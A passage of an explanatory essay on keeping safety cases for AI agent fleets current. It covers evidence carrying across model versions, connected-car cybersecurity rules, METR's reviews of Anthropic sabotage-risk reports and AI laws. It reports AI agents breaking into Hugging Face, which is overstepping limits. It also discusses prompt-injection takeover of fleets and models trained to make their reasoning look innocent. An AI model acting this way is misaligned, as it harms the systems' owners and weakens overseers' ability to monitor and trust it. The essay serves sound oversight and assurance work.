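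Weekly releases weaken the evidence further, because a year without a takeover then covers 52 versions of the software, each run for only a week. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. Such a year still provides some evidence that common, untargeted injections rarely work on the fleet, and it gives the company a good estimate of how often its monitors raise false alarms.

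### Carrying assurance over to the next version

A developer could answer that version 7.1 of a model is almost the same as version 7, so evidence about one should count for both. Developers already reason this way. According to reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either.

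Relying on evidence from an earlier model version is fairly reasonable for broad abilities, which tend to grow gradually. It is less reasonable for resistance to attack, because a small change to a model can make one particular text start working as an attack, and an attacker needs only one. Old evidence of weakness therefore carries over better than old evidence of strength. A text that hijacked version 7 is well worth trying on version 7.1, but 10,000 failed attacks on version 7 don't show that all of them would fail on 7.1. The DeepMind reviewers are also concerned that developers are trying to build some of the abilities whose absence a safety case may rely on.

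An improved version can also be harder to assess than the one it replaces. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a deliberately conservative method for using an old system's record to assess a new one. Caution makes sense because a rarer weakness is easier to miss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that version 7 has a weakness that appears in one test in 100, and otherwise it has none. In version 7.1, any such weakness would appear in only one test in 1,000. After 500 clean tests of version 7, the chance that the weakness exists would be below 1%. After 500 clean tests of version 7.1, it would still be about 38%. A company that assumed the clean tests implied the same expected failure rate for both versions would underestimate the new version's rate almost sixfold.

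The company can safely reuse evidence about unchanged components if everything else that evidence depends on is also unchanged. It should use old results about the model mainly to decide where to attack first when testing.

### How the rules for connected cars work

Carmakers also have to keep large, connected fleets secure for years after selling them. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile network, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2020, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two rules for connected cars, and the EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024.

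UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to show a government authority that it can identify and manage risks during development, production and use, including risks from its suppliers. The carmaker must also watch for attacks on cars already on the road, respond to them, and report to the authority at least once a year. The threats it must consider include attacks through its own servers, which are the equivalent of an agent fleet's management layer.

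Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each car runs, and work out whether an update affects anything that the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing the update, which makes partial re-argument a legal requirement. The regulation also provides for an identification number that lets an inspector check whether a car has the approved software. The office company has no equivalent for a rented model that its provider can change without notice.

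The comparison has limits. A car's software mostly stays the same between updates, but an agent's behaviour can change whenever it saves a note. Unlike cars, agents also read emails from strangers and decide whether to act on them. A carmaker is clearly responsible for the whole vehicle, while the office fleet depends on a model developer, dozens of toolmakers and the company itself, none of whom sees everything. The authority's certificate for a carmaker's processes lasts up to three years, and a fleet that gets a new model every two months would go through 18 models in that time.

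Neither regulation sets a numerical limit on the risk of joint compromise. A carmaker has to show that it manages the risk well, but not, for example, that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of taking over more than 1% of its cars. Agent operators could usefully copy the carmaker's duty to keep monitoring cars after they are sold and to assess every update before releasing it.

### Who checks the case

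AI developers have few outside reviewers to turn to. METR's early review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is still the best-documented one. Bowman and colleagues explain that Anthropic didn't call the report a safety case because it described the existing risk and did not try to prove that the risk was below a preset level.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. METR saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts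 of its report. The original answer seems to have been an honest mistake, which is a good reason to have outside review.

METR had to take a good deal on trust. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but could interview only one before publication. It couldn't directly check the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, though the company made no changes.

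METR's review ran from 20 August to 28 October, and by the end Anthropic had released newer models. METR dealt with this partly by judging that the conclusion would also hold for other models within the limits set out in the report. METR also complained that the report didn't make clear which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. In a dynamic safety case, those would be the validity conditions.

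Later reviews were also tied to particular versions. METR (2026) reviewed two successive drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised another update if the published text changed enough to affect its opinion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, and participants had no right to approve its text. METR called this a meaningful improvement but acknowledged that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

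Access became a bigger dispute after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators could also test how the behaviour changes when developers remove parts of that data.

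Wijk and colleagues had much less than this when they investigated. OpenAI limited them to one week of activity and seven questions, and it could redact their report. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI did let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate. Critics argued that an investigation on these terms isn't independent, since the company could decline to invite the same people next time. The criticism is fair, although the investigators published plenty that was embarrassing to OpenAI. A reviewer of a fleet's safety case would need at least the right to choose which week to examine.

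### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a safety case. For its most capable models, a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's serious risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, and usually at least every six months. It also needs outside evaluators in most cases. One exception is a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, so some assurance can carry over from the earlier model.

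The American state laws ask for less argument and more disclosure:

- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for a report.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

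A developer may promise little in its published framework about keeping its safety cases up to date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

None of these four sets of rules requires anyone to argue that outsiders can't take over many agents at once. They apply to companies that develop the most capable models, and they mainly address catastrophes. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A hijacking that cost the office company $10 million would fall far below that threshold, and the company doesn't develop models.

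Ordinary security law applies to some operators that the AI laws don't cover. If a European bank ran the office fleet, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act would require it to notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours. The act also requires the more important financial firms to let skilled testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. Such a test could include an attempt to take over the bank's agents, but a fleet with weekly releases would go through about 150 versions before the next test.
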